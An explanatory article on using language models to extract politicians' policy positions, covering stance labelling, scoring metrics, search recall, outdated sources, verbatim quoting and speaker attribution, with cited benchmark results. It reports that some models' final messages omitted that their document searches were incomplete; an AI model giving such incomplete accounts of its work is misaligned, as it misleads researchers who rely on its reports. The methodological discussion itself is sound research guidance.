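# How reliably language models extract policy positions from officials' public statements

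## What it means to extract a policy position from a statement

Extracting a policy position means recording, from an official's public statements, whether they support a proposal, oppose it, support it with conditions, or have not yet taken a position. The result is usually a label or number for each official. Political scientists have done this by hand for decades, mostly with party manifestos. In the last few years, many have started using language models such as Claude or GPT to do the reading, and have extended the work to speeches, hearings, interviews and posts. The task is trivial when an official says "I will vote no on this bill," but officials seldom speak that directly.

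When reporters asked John Thune, the Republican majority leader of the US Senate, about the most advanced AI systems on 14 September 2026, he said, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Extracting a position of the form "Thune supports X" from that remark requires determining whose words these are, what X is, how strongly he committed himself to it, and the date as of which the claim holds.

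When reporters asked whether AI poses an existential threat to humanity, Thune answered that he saw "some potential consequential risks". A hurried reader could conclude that he fears human extinction, but it was the reporters who raised the existential threat. In an interview nine days later, he discussed the President's views as well as his own. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) quotes him as saying that Donald Trump is "not really dug in" against guardrails. This is good evidence of what Thune thinks about Trump but weak evidence of what Trump thinks, since Trump had publicly called the fears about AI safety a "hoax".

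X is harder to pin down, because "guardrails" names no particular policy. On the same Monday, Trump posted that a strong and smart president was the only control or "guardrails" AI needed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress might need to do something, but that guardrails already existed and corporate responsibility was a big part of them. Three leading Republicans therefore used the same word for a new law, the President himself, and the rules already in place. A senator who supports guardrails could also vote against all three of the serious bills on frontier AI that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted by 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous systems, but the MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced system's release, while the FRONTIER Act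 prescribes the least.

Thune's phrase "make sense to me" approves of an idea without promising anything, and in the same exchange he urged a "light touch". His bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar shows roughly how much regulation he supports. It would require AI companies to report serious risks and plan for them, but would leave testing before release voluntary. Thune also told Kight that he worried about giving the executive branch too much power through Commerce Department rulemaking.

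The date of Thune's statement matters because the bill kept being delayed. On 14 September, he hoped to reintroduce it soon. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce any bipartisan bill before the election. Two of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted were new that week. In December, an undated entry reading "Thune: supports AI guardrails" would look like a comment on bills he had not been asked about.

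### Statement, target, stance, position

A *statement* is one recorded utterance by an official, such as a speech passage, an interview answer, a hearing remark or a post. A *target* is the specific proposal or claim toward which someone takes a stance, such as "federal law should override state AI laws". A *stance* is what one statement expresses toward one target, which can be support, opposition, conditional support or none. A *position* is what the official holds on that target over time, and a researcher has to infer it from statements, votes and bills together.

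The position extracted from a statement depends heavily on the form of the target. Walker and Angst (2025), in *Promises and pitfalls of using LLMs to identify actor stances*, studied what organisations named in Swiss newspapers thought about urban transport. They wrote each target as a sentence about what should happen, such as "Air travel should be reduced", to which a reader can answer yes, no or neither. Thune's September remarks give quite different answers when judged against targets of this kind.

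| Target | What Thune's remarks and bill support |
|---|---|
| Congress should act on frontier AI | Support, with a "light touch" |
| Companies should have to report serious risks | Support, inferred from his bill |
| Companies should have to test systems before release | Opposition, inferred from his resistance to the Democrats' demand |
| The Commerce Department should write AI rules | Reluctance, stated as a worry about executive power |
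| Government should approve each system before release | None |

Stance is also separate from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language. Older automated work often confused the two. Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025) write in *What you say and how you say it* that political texts increasingly require measuring them separately. A senator who spends ten minutes on job losses, fraud and rogue machines may be using those dangers to argue for a bill. Trump's post about the strong and smart president is cheerful but opposes regulation. Thune complained to Kight of people "doing a lot of fear mongering" in the same interview in which he defended his own bill, so a method that counted hostile words could classify him as an opponent of the bill.

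Concern about AI is also different from a policy position. "I do think that the threats are real," Thune told Kight, and many officials would now say the same. An official can believe this without having a view on whether Congress, the White House or the companies should deal with the threats. Thune said he understood Trump to prefer letting companies work out how to secure their systems. A record of who worries about AI is therefore a poor guide to who would vote for a law on it, although the two are easy to confuse because worried people often do want laws.

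Even with a clear target, someone has to decide how much a reader may infer. Walker and Angst wrote rules for the annotators who labelled their texts by hand. An actor who argued for a "car-free" city was not counted as supporting fewer parking spaces, since some people think that fewer spaces means more cars circling in search of one. But a company that appeared beside its own electric product was counted as supporting electric transport, even if it expressed no view. If an actor took two stances at different times, annotators recorded the later one. These rules are sensible, but another team could reasonably have chosen others. A model that declined to infer a policy view from a car maker's product would have scored lower under these rules.

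### From hand coding to language models

For most of the field's history, people did this reading. The Manifesto Project, which labels the policy content of election programmes, and the Comparative Policy Agendas Project spent decades and millions of dollars on the work and used hundreds of trained annotators. The Manifesto Project covers more than three million sentences from 5,000 manifestos. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* that nobody can afford to repeat this work, so it is unknown how reproducible the labels are. Some researchers turned to crowds of untrained online workers, but they typically needed dozens of workers for a single document.

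A cheaper alternative was to count words. A program compares how often certain words occur in different texts, or represents words as vectors, and places the texts on a scale without interpreting what they mean. Benoit and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two pro-worker sentences. One, from Marx's *Das Kapital*, likens capital to a vampire that lives by sucking living labour. The other, from the British Liberal Democrats' 2019 manifesto, promises an independent review on how to set a living wage. Any reader can see that the first is far more radical, but word counts don't reliably capture the difference.

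Classifiers, programs that learn a labelling task from examples, came between word counts and language models. They do better than word counts, but Walker and Angst note that the labelled examples they need are often missing or too expensive to produce. Language models removed much of that expense. A researcher gives the model a text and a target, asks for the stance in ordinary language, and can change the target without hiring anyone to label new examples. Benoit and colleagues had three models summarise and score whole party manifestos. Walker and Angst, however, concluded that their own results warranted "at best cautious optimism", and advised researchers to weigh using a model against labelling a representative sample by hand. The Llama 3 variants they tested, like the GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the manifesto study, are well behind the models of late 2026, so their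 scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do. Deciding what counts as a correct answer is still a problem with newer models.

### Scoring a labeller

Researchers test a human or machine labeller against *reference labels*, which are human judgments, or a stand-in for them, that are treated as correct. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference labels. Accuracy is very misleading when one category dominates, and in political text that category is usually "no position".

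Suppose that of 100 statements 60 take no position on the target, 30 support it and 10 oppose it. A labeller who answers "no position" every time is right 60 times and has learned nothing about anybody. *Macro-F1* exposes this. For each category, precision is the share of the labels given that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the labeller found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

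The F1 score for a label is twice the number of statements correctly given that label, divided by the number given it plus the number that should have been. The labeller that marks every statement "no position" has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 is 0.75. Its F1 is zero for both support and opposition. Macro-F1 is the average of the three scores, 0.25.

Suppose another labeller tries to identify the position in each statement. She finds 22 of the 30 supporting statements and 8 of the 10 opposing ones, but reads a stance into half of the 60 that have none. She labels 37 statements as "no position", 43 as support and 20 as opposition. She too is right 60 times in 100, but her F1 scores are 0.62 for no position, 0.60 for support and 0.53 for opposition.

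| Labeller | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no position" | 60% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Tries, and over-reads | 60% | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The middle column is a variant of macro-F1 that weights each category by its size. Walker and Angst used it, and their best result was 0.73. As the first row shows, weighting reduces the penalty for neglecting rare categories, so a weighted 0.73 is not equivalent to a plain macro-F1 of 0.73. Neither version gives extra weight to reversals, so labelling a supporter as an opponent lowers the score about as much as labelling her as silent, though the first error misrepresents her more.

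Reference labels have a weakness of their own, which is that careful people disagree. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures by how much, with a correction for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. With the 60/30/10 mix above, two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would disagree on about 54 statements in 100. If two real annotators agree on 80 statements in 100 and disagree on 20, alpha is 1 − 20/54, or about 0.63.

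Walker and Angst used an agreement score that they do not identify as alpha, so their numbers are not directly comparable with alpha scores. Three of their four batches, each with two annotators, scored 0.62 or 0.63, and the batch with three annotators scored 0.41. They describe the baseline as "far from a stable" truth. To repair it, the whole team discussed every disagreement until it reached a consensus, and dropped the few paragraphs on which it could not, reducing the set from 1,786 paragraphs to 1,710. The procedure is reasonable, but it removes the paragraphs on which human readers could not agree, so a model's score on the rest is probably slightly inflated.

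Disagreement of this size limits what any test can show. If a tenth of the reference labels are wrong, a flawless model will score about 90%, and a model that scores 95% is reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes. If two experts agree with each other on 80 statements in 100 and a model agrees with one of them on 82, the model may be as good as an expert, but the test cannot show that it is better.

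Substitutes for human labels have a different problem. Benoit and colleagues compared their models' manifesto scores with surveys that told country specialists to use everything they knew about a party, with the manifesto as only one possible source. Those ratings describe the party's position rather than the content of its manifesto. Even if a model read the text perfectly and used nothing else, its scores could differ from the ratings wherever a party's manifesto departs from its reputation.

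### How errors add up

A stance label is one link in a longer process. In full, the work runs as follows:

1. Find the official's statements on the subject.
2. Copy the words exactly.
3. Credit them to the right speaker.
4. Classify the stance toward the target.
5. Resolve hedges, the words such as "could", "in principle" or "if" that limit commitment.
6. Combine the labels from many statements into a position or a score.
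7. Publish the result, often as a position map: a table, chart or database that assigns a position to each of many officials.

The first five steps act on each statement separately. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, all five will be right for about 77% of statements (0.95⁵). For all five to be right for 95% of statements, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

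Errors at different steps are rarely independent, because some statements are harder than others. A long answer full of reported speech and half-sentences can lead a model to get both the speaker and the stance wrong. Topics that confuse people also tend to confuse models. For example, Walker and Angst's annotators agreed least on cutting parking spaces, and the smaller models also struggled there. When one model performs several steps, a single misunderstanding can cause errors in all of them. The share of statements with no errors would be 95% if the failures always fell on the same statements and 75% if they never overlapped. The 77% figure is therefore close to the worst case, and real pipelines may get more statements entirely right.

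A damaged statement can still yield the right label. For example, a remark credited to the wrong Democrat may produce the right stance if the two Democrats agree. Such accidental matches are less likely for officials who break with their party, who are often the ones readers most want to know about.

Clustered errors do the most harm at the sixth step, when a researcher combines many statements by one person. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but repeated ones do not. For example, a model might read every use of "guardrails" as support for a new law. If a politician uses the word in ten remarks to mean the rules already in force, the model makes the same error ten times, and the final record looks better supported than if it had made the error once.

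## Finding an official's statements and copying them exactly

A model can classify only the statements it receives, and it gets them in one of two ways. A researcher may give it a fixed archive to search, such as hearing transcripts, the Congressional Record (the official account of floor debate in the US Congress) and members' downloaded posts. Or the model may search the web itself, following an instruction such as "find what each senator has said about licensing AI developers". With an archive, the researcher knows what the search covered and another team can repeat it. The web contains far more material, but it changes daily, and nobody can list what the search missed.

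### Searching an archive or the web

Recent models judge individual documents well but miss many relevant ones when searching a large collection. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten collections of legal, medical, programming and fact-checking documents. The models had to return every document that met a condition, and about one in twenty documents did. On random halves of each collection, GPT-6.1-Sol found 63% of the relevant documents, GPT-6-Astra 70% and Opus 5.5 82%. Opus 5.5 had the best F1 score, 0.64. When the models instead judged samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, all three scored at least 0.93. Part of that gap arises because a collection with few relevant documents has more irrelevant ones to return by mistake, but this doesn't explain the relevant documents the models missed.

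The GPT models missed many relevant documents because they read only a small sample, then wrote a program with search rules and ran it over everything else. In the largest collection, GPT-6.1-Sol looked at 295 of 290,956 documents before writing its rules. This method worked worse on larger collections. The two GPT models found 80% and 84% of the relevant documents when searching a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% when searching the whole. A rule that searched hearing transcripts for "artificial intelligence" would similarly miss a senator who spoke only of chatbots, deepfakes or data centres.

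A researcher may never learn that a search missed something, because the GPT models' final message did not mention that the search was incomplete in 184 of 200 runs. Opus 5.5 included a warning that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs. It also found more, because it split the documents among copies of a smaller model, which read most of them, but it cost $317 against $36 for GPT-6.1-Sol. A simple program that passed every document to the cheap GPT-6-Luna found nearly as many passages as Opus 5.5 for $29, though more than half of what it returned was irrelevant. For a position map, the program is probably the better choice, because a stronger model can discard irrelevant passages later but cannot recover missing ones. Dividing the archive by official also helps, because the model can then read each person's documents in full.

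Results are less certain when models must search the web. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 200 questions that require collecting many small facts into one table, much as a map of lawmakers does. A row in such a map might hold an official's name, quotation, date and stance. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system that divides this work among several agents, and reports that it found 80% of the individual entries. Its F1 score for complete rows was only 0.57, because one wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong.

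Chatbots also keep answering when a search returns little. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 97.8% of its answers about the news and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%. Citations and accuracy both dropped for questions in Hindi, probably because the search returned too little relevant material. The same problem may arise in English for a state legislator covered by only one county newspaper.

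*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models were unreliable even with web search, but did well with a curated database of fact-checks. This supports using a fixed archive rather than web search, although a database of professional verdicts helps a model much more than a collection of speeches would.

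### What neither route finds

Both routes miss some statements. A text search cannot find a remark on local radio or at a town hall unless someone has transcribed it. Local newspapers are often behind paywalls. A deleted post can be found only if an archive copied it first. Official hearing transcripts may appear months after the hearing, so even an archive of every published transcript can be out of date.

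Even the official sources differ widely in whom they cover. *Adapting Public Personas* (2025) describes a collection of US legislators' policy statements. Only 288 of 540 legislators had usable statements in the "Issues" section of their official websites, while 515 had Facebook posts from the five months to mid-November 2024. Using only the websites would have left out almost half of Congress.

A search is most likely to miss officials who speak rarely. If it finds each relevant statement with a probability of 63%, the rate for GPT-6.1-Sol, and its misses are independent, it will entirely miss an official with one relevant statement 37% of the time and an official with five less than 1% of the time. In practice the misses are not independent, because a person who avoids the expected keywords once will probably avoid them again, so the search will also miss some officials who speak often.

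Both routes can also return an old remark as current. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. They added one outdated document to questions that models already answered correctly. Without instructions to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

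Dates alone did not solve this. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the guidance changed and one after, and the answers hardly changed. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the two larger models switched to the right answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. Politicians almost never say when an earlier statement stops reflecting their position.

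The researcher therefore has to store the date of every statement and give the model the later statements alongside the earlier ones. In the same study, ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were right. Wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. This is a risk with web pages because a republished article may carry a new date.

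### "Nothing found" is not a position

When a search returns nothing for an official, a researcher who records the official's position as "neutral" or, worse, "unconcerned" is making a claim about the official's view without evidence. The official may have said nothing, spoken on local radio, or used words the search did not cover.

The effect on a map can be large. For example, a search covering two parties of 50 members each might find statements on a bill from 30 members of party A and 10 of party B, with those who spoke divided in the same proportions in each party. Support is scored as +1, opposition as −1 and a declared "undecided" as 0.

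| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 50 |
| Members with a statement | 30 | 10 |
| Support / oppose / undecided | 18 / 9 / 3 | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Average of those who spoke | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Average if silence counts as neutral | +0.18 | +0.06 |

Counting silence as neutral makes party A look three times as favourable as party B, only because party A's members talked more or the search covered them better. If a better search next year finds statements from 20 more members of party B, split in the same proportions, the map will show the party's average rising from 0.06 to 0.18 even though nobody changed their mind.

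Leaving silent members out of the average is better, but it assumes that they would divide as the others did, and people who speak about a bill often care about it more. The search found that 24 of the 100 members support the bill and that the positions of 60 are unknown. If the members who declared themselves undecided remain undecided, the true number of supporters could be anywhere from 24 to 84.

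When a search turns up nothing, the safest entry is "no statement found", with the archives searched and the date of the search. This entry should be kept separate from a stance of "none", which describes an official who spoke about the subject without taking a side. The distinction affects many entries. For example, one map of Congress's views on AI found no substantial quotations from 151 members.

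### Why a model can misquote text it has just read

A search engine extracts a statement by displaying the source passage itself, whereas a language model generates new text. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes several kinds of answer between extraction and generation. One is the quoted generation, in which quotations match the source word for word, keep their original meaning and are clearly separated from the model's own words.

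A model can copy a statement exactly, but nothing in the way it writes guarantees that it will. Even inside quotation marks, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each as a likely continuation of everything before it, including the source, rather than copying a block of text. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) traces this weakness to training, which rewards low average error per token rather than a perfect long passage. Further training to be helpful and concise may also lead a model to tidy or condense the wording. The result can be an *altered quotation*, in which real words are changed but still presented as exact. An *invented quotation*, which nobody said, is a different failure, and some have appeared in print.

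*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined where models make copying errors. Models usually scored the correct next token far above the alternatives, and errors clustered where the gap was narrow. At those points, a model substituted a plausible wrong token, continued past the end of the passage or stopped too early. One model, asked for a full laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence because it treated the full stop as the end. The same error in a political quotation might omit a qualification, such as a following sentence that begins with "but".

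DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the large commercial models tested, reproduced the requested contract clauses exactly only 56% of the time. The 44% failure rate overstates how often a model would garble a short quotation, because it also counts cases where the model chose the wrong start or end of the clause. Three smaller models averaged 52% over all the copying tasks and 91% after further training on them, so training can fix much of the failure.

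Repetition makes copying harder. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce long, repetitive strings. Its explanation is that a model looks for similar text earlier on and continues from there, so repeated passages can send it to the wrong place. The strings were artificial, mostly ones and zeros, and ordinary prose repeats far less, but politicians do reuse phrases. If a senator says "we need guardrails" twice in one hearing and finishes the thought differently each time, a model might join the first opening to the second ending.

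Instructions also make a large difference. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had models extract parents' concerns, in the parents' own words, from ten interview transcripts. The prompt did not say that quotations had to be verbatim. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations, 95% were exact, compared with only 47% of GPT-5.4's. In the September study of medical guidelines described below, whose prompt did require verbatim wording, 97% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed. The tests also differ in language and material, but it still makes sense to ask explicitly for exact wording.

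### The exact-match check

Because the source text is available, a simple program can check each quotation without using a model at all.

1. Store the source text, with its date, place and link, before the model reads it.
2. Have the model return each quotation together with the identifier of its source.
3. Normalise both texts: collapse repeated spaces and line breaks, and turn curly quotation marks and long dashes into one standard form.
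4. Search that source for the quotation as one continuous string.
5. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, search for each fragment and confirm that they occur in the same order.
6. Reject a quotation that fails, or flag it for a person to read.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used exact matching to check quotations on a large scale. GPT-4o-mini extracted quotations from online posts about companion chatbots, and the researchers kept only those that appeared as continuous strings in the original post. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The researchers kept posts without a verified quotation only as diagnostic records.

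Step 3 should standardise punctuation without deleting it, because deleting the comma from "No, state laws should stand" turns it into "No state laws should stand", which means the opposite.

A check that is too strict rejects some genuine quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which covers questions about Canadian law, found that the model Nemotron often joined the opening words of a provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between. A plain string search would have wrongly marked these quotations as fabricated, even though each piece was genuine. *GRACE* therefore sorted quotations into tiers, from an exact match down to unsupported, and accepted joined fragments if every piece occurred in the act. This suits statutes, because subparagraphs are written to be read with the opening words, but in speech, leaving out words can reverse the meaning. For example, a model could shorten "I would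 support almost anything before a federal licensing regime" to "I would support … a federal licensing regime". That quotation would pass step 5 because both fragments are genuine and in order, so a person should read every political quotation that contains an ellipsis.

Spoken remarks may also exist in several versions. Captions contain mishearings, and members of Congress may revise their remarks before the Congressional Record prints them, so a check against either text can reject an accurate quotation from a video.

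Having a second model check quotations is no substitute for a string search. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed legal citations to point to the wrong page of the right case, and GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these errors. Most of the altered citations contained quotations. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page, so a string search would have caught them. GPT-5 had accepted pages that were merely on the same topic, and two pages of one Senate hearing on AI would be at least as similar.

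### Exact words, unsupported claims

A quotation can pass the check and still mislead, because the check confirms only that the words occur in the source. The next sentence in the source may reverse their meaning, or the words may not support the claim they are quoted for. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that, in journalism tasks, models seldom invented facts and more often added interpretations that the documents did not support.

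In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured this gap in September 2026 by testing fourteen models on 222 synthetic clinical questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation for each claim. A program checked whether the quotations were exact, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. Another model then judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim (strict support) or at least some of it (lenient support).

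| Model | Quotations that passed | Lenient support | Strict support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.8% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 83.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 87.4% | 36.2% |

The support columns cover only claims with at least one passing quotation. Eleven of the fourteen models passed the quotation check at least 94% of the time, so recent models can copy short passages from clean text when told to. Models that copied accurately did not necessarily support their claims well. For example, Opus 5 had the best record for exact wording but one of the worst for strict support.

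Opus 5 wrote in one answer that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation did not mention when to start. Unsupported additions like this made up 87% of the shortfalls in support. Another 9% overstated the strength of a recommendation, as when "should" becomes "must". The missing evidence was usually nearby. Searching the sections Opus 5 had read raised the share of its claims with full support from 37% to 85%. Asking each model for quotations that covered every point of a claim raised strict support by 11 percentage points on average.

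The exact percentages are approximate. Opus 5's share of fully supported claims varied between 37% and 43% over three runs, and GPT-5.4's strict support was 64% rather than 77% when judged by a stricter model, Grok 4.3. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the main judge about 90% of the time. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between strict and lenient support.

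These results apply only partly to politics. Guidelines are edited prose in a single voice, with words such as "should" chosen carefully, and the questions were designed to have answers in the text. A hearing transcript has interruptions, half-sentences and several speakers, and often contains no answer, so the copying may be less accurate and the answers less well supported. But "supports the bill" is a much simpler claim than a dose with a starting date, and leaves less room for unsupported detail. The danger in politics is more often the 9% problem, in which a model reports that a senator who "could" support a bill does support it.

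Builders of political tools have begun to require exact quotation. *Who Speaks Matters* (2026) presents a system that summarises Italian parliamentary debates. Every quotation in a summary must match a passage of the official transcript, and every parliamentary group must be represented so that the most talkative members do not dominate. This makes the summary fairer, but a map of individual officials would still need an entry for each member who never spoke.

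## Crediting words to the right speaker

A quotation can match its source word for word and still be credited to the wrong person. The exact-match check cannot catch this *misattribution* because it checks only the words. Models are good at identifying the speaker when they read a hearing transcript that names each one, but poor at it when they receive a sentence with no context and have to recall the speaker from their training text. A record of officials' positions should therefore never depend on recall.

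### When the source names the speaker

Novels provide a large test of this skill, because annotators have marked who says each line in many of them. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (August 2026), Michel, Attali and Epure reported the best result so far on one such collection, which has more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels. Their system credited 94.5% of the quotations to the right character. It first finds a nearby word or phrase that refers to the speaker, such as a name, "she" or "the colonel", and then links it to a character, for example "he" to Mr Bennet.

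Accuracy depends on how clearly the text identifies the speaker. Michel and colleagues compared their system with Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024.

| How the novel identifies the speaker | Best system | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| By name ("Emma said") | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| By a pronoun or description ("she said") | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Not at all, as in a run of dialogue | 89.3% | 81.8% |
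| All quotations | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The winning system is a smaller program that scores candidate speakers and doesn't generate text, so it is not a language model in the sense used here. Michel and colleagues trained it on other novels from the same collection. Current language models are far more capable than Llama 3 8B and would probably beat its 89.8%. The test was also somewhat easier than it sounds, because every system received a list of the characters and the scores cover only characters mentioned at least ten times in the novel. A similar list exists for congressional hearings, since the committee publishes the names of its members and witnesses.

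Part of the improvement came from reading more text at once. Earlier systems took one quotation at a time with a little text around it, while the new one reads a long passage and assigns speakers to all its quotations together. Its accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.5% when the passage grew from 500 tokens to 2,000. Researchers who cut a long transcript into short pieces to save money may be separating quotations from their speakers' names.

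Quotations are easier to attribute in official hearing transcripts than in novels, because transcripts print a name before each speaker's turn. A program can split the transcript at those names and label each piece with its speaker before a model reads it. The model then returns the quotation, and the program supplies the speaker. This removes most opportunities for misattribution, although the speaker may still be quoting someone else.

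Attribution is harder in news reports. *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) labels each factual claim and its source in 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles. About two-thirds of the sourced claims were paraphrases, and about a third of the sources were unnamed. The best of several small models trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, but that score covers 18 kinds of label, including the type of source, so it only partly measures attribution. Human annotators also agreed less about where paraphrases began and ended than about direct quotations (0.67 against 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, an agreement score corrected for chance). A record of positions should mark paraphrases in the press as the reporter's wording.

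### When the model has to remember

Models are much less reliable when they name a speaker from memory. In April 2026, Berman, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave eleven models quotations of 5 to 30 words from a wide range of public figures and asked for the author of each. The quotations came from AttriBench, which has two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were among the strongest, named the right person for about 25–27% of the quotations in one set and 21–23% in the other. At least six of the eleven models stayed below 10%.

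For a map of officials' positions, the wrong answers matter more than the low score. In the first set, GPT-5.1 named the right speaker for 26.7% of the quotations, no speaker for about 13%, and the wrong speaker for about 60%. A tool that filled in missing speakers this way would produce mostly false entries.

Berman and colleagues turned off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, for every model that had it except GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting. None of the models could search the web. A current model that reasons and searches would probably do much better, but it would be finding a source and reading the name from it.

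Every model did better with more famous authors. To separate fame from race and sex, Berman and colleagues matched authors by the number of Google results for their names. Accuracy was still highest for White men. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women. Nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian ones. Differences in how often web pages print a quotation beside its author's name are unlikely to explain these gaps, because a check on about 3,200 of the quotations found similar counts for White men, White women, Black men and Black women.

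Even the least famous authors in AttriBench had at least 1,000 Google results, so models could do worse on statements by an obscure state legislator. Berman and colleagues also suggest that a model sometimes picks a name because the sentence sounds like something that person would say. In politics, such guesses would misattribute surprising statements. For example, a model might credit a Republican's call for strict licensing of AI companies to a prominent Democrat.

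Models also leave names out. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to summarize the context in which a quotation was written, in a prompt that did not mention the author, its attribution accuracy fell to 13.0%. It named nobody for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. If summaries of a legislative debate followed the same pattern, a later search by name would miss more of what Black women said than of what White men said.

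Most of these failures disappear when the prompt includes the right name. Berman and colleagues gave the models five quotations with their authors, including the right one, and accuracy was nearly perfect when the prompt asked for the author directly. When it asked only about the context, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name about 4% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick failed for 15% of quotations by White men and 26% of those by Black women. Prompts should therefore ask for the speaker explicitly, even when the source makes the speaker obvious.

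### Whose words and whose view

A model can credit a statement to the wrong person even when the passage names everyone involved. The examples below are invented unless they name a real politician.

A news story may read, "Smith called Jones on Tuesday about the licensing bill. He could not vote for it as written, he said." Either man could be "he". If a search tool returns only the second sentence, the model gets no name and may take one from the headline. Models should be allowed to answer that the speaker is unclear, because otherwise they will usually pick somebody.

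Copying the speaker's name from a hearing transcript can credit a claim to the wrong person. If a senator says, "Dr Lee told us that licensing would hand the market to three companies," the transcript prints the senator's name above that sentence. A program that copies the name credits her with Lee's claim, even though she may have repeated it to attack it. Members also place letters and articles in the hearing record, so a search for a member's name can return pages that someone else wrote.

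Officials often describe a position in order to reject it. A congressman might say, "Some of my colleagues believe that any rule on AI is a gift to China. I don't." A model that quotes "any rule on AI is a gift to China" under his name has the right words and the right speaker but reverses his view. One remedy is to record the speaker and the person whose view the words express in separate fields. The model also needs the sentences on either side of the quotation.

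When a spokesperson says that a senator "has serious concerns" about a bill, the record can reasonably count the remark as the senator's, but it should note who spoke, because politicians sometimes disown what their staff have said. If forty members sign a joint letter that makes five demands, each has endorsed the whole letter, though some may care about only one demand. "Signed a letter calling for X" is accurate, while "said X" suggests a personal remark that no signatory made.

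Officials can also share a name. Two Republicans named Mike Rogers, one from Alabama and one from Michigan, served in the US House together from 2003 to 2015, so name and party were not enough to tell them apart. The Congressional Record adds the state when members share a surname, but a newspaper clipping may print only "Rep. Johnson". Congress gives every member a permanent identifier in its biographical directory, and storing it with each statement prevents later confusion. This works only if someone first matches the name to the right member, which usually requires the date and the state.

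Chatbots now write some of what officials say. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature in Canada, was criticising a bill to create a utilities advocate when he read out, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". This was the chatbot's comment on its own draft, and nobody in the chamber reacted, according to Beschizza's *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (2026). Oliver later apologised (IBTimes UK, *Viral Canadian Politician Who Read AI Slop in Speech Apologises*, 2026).

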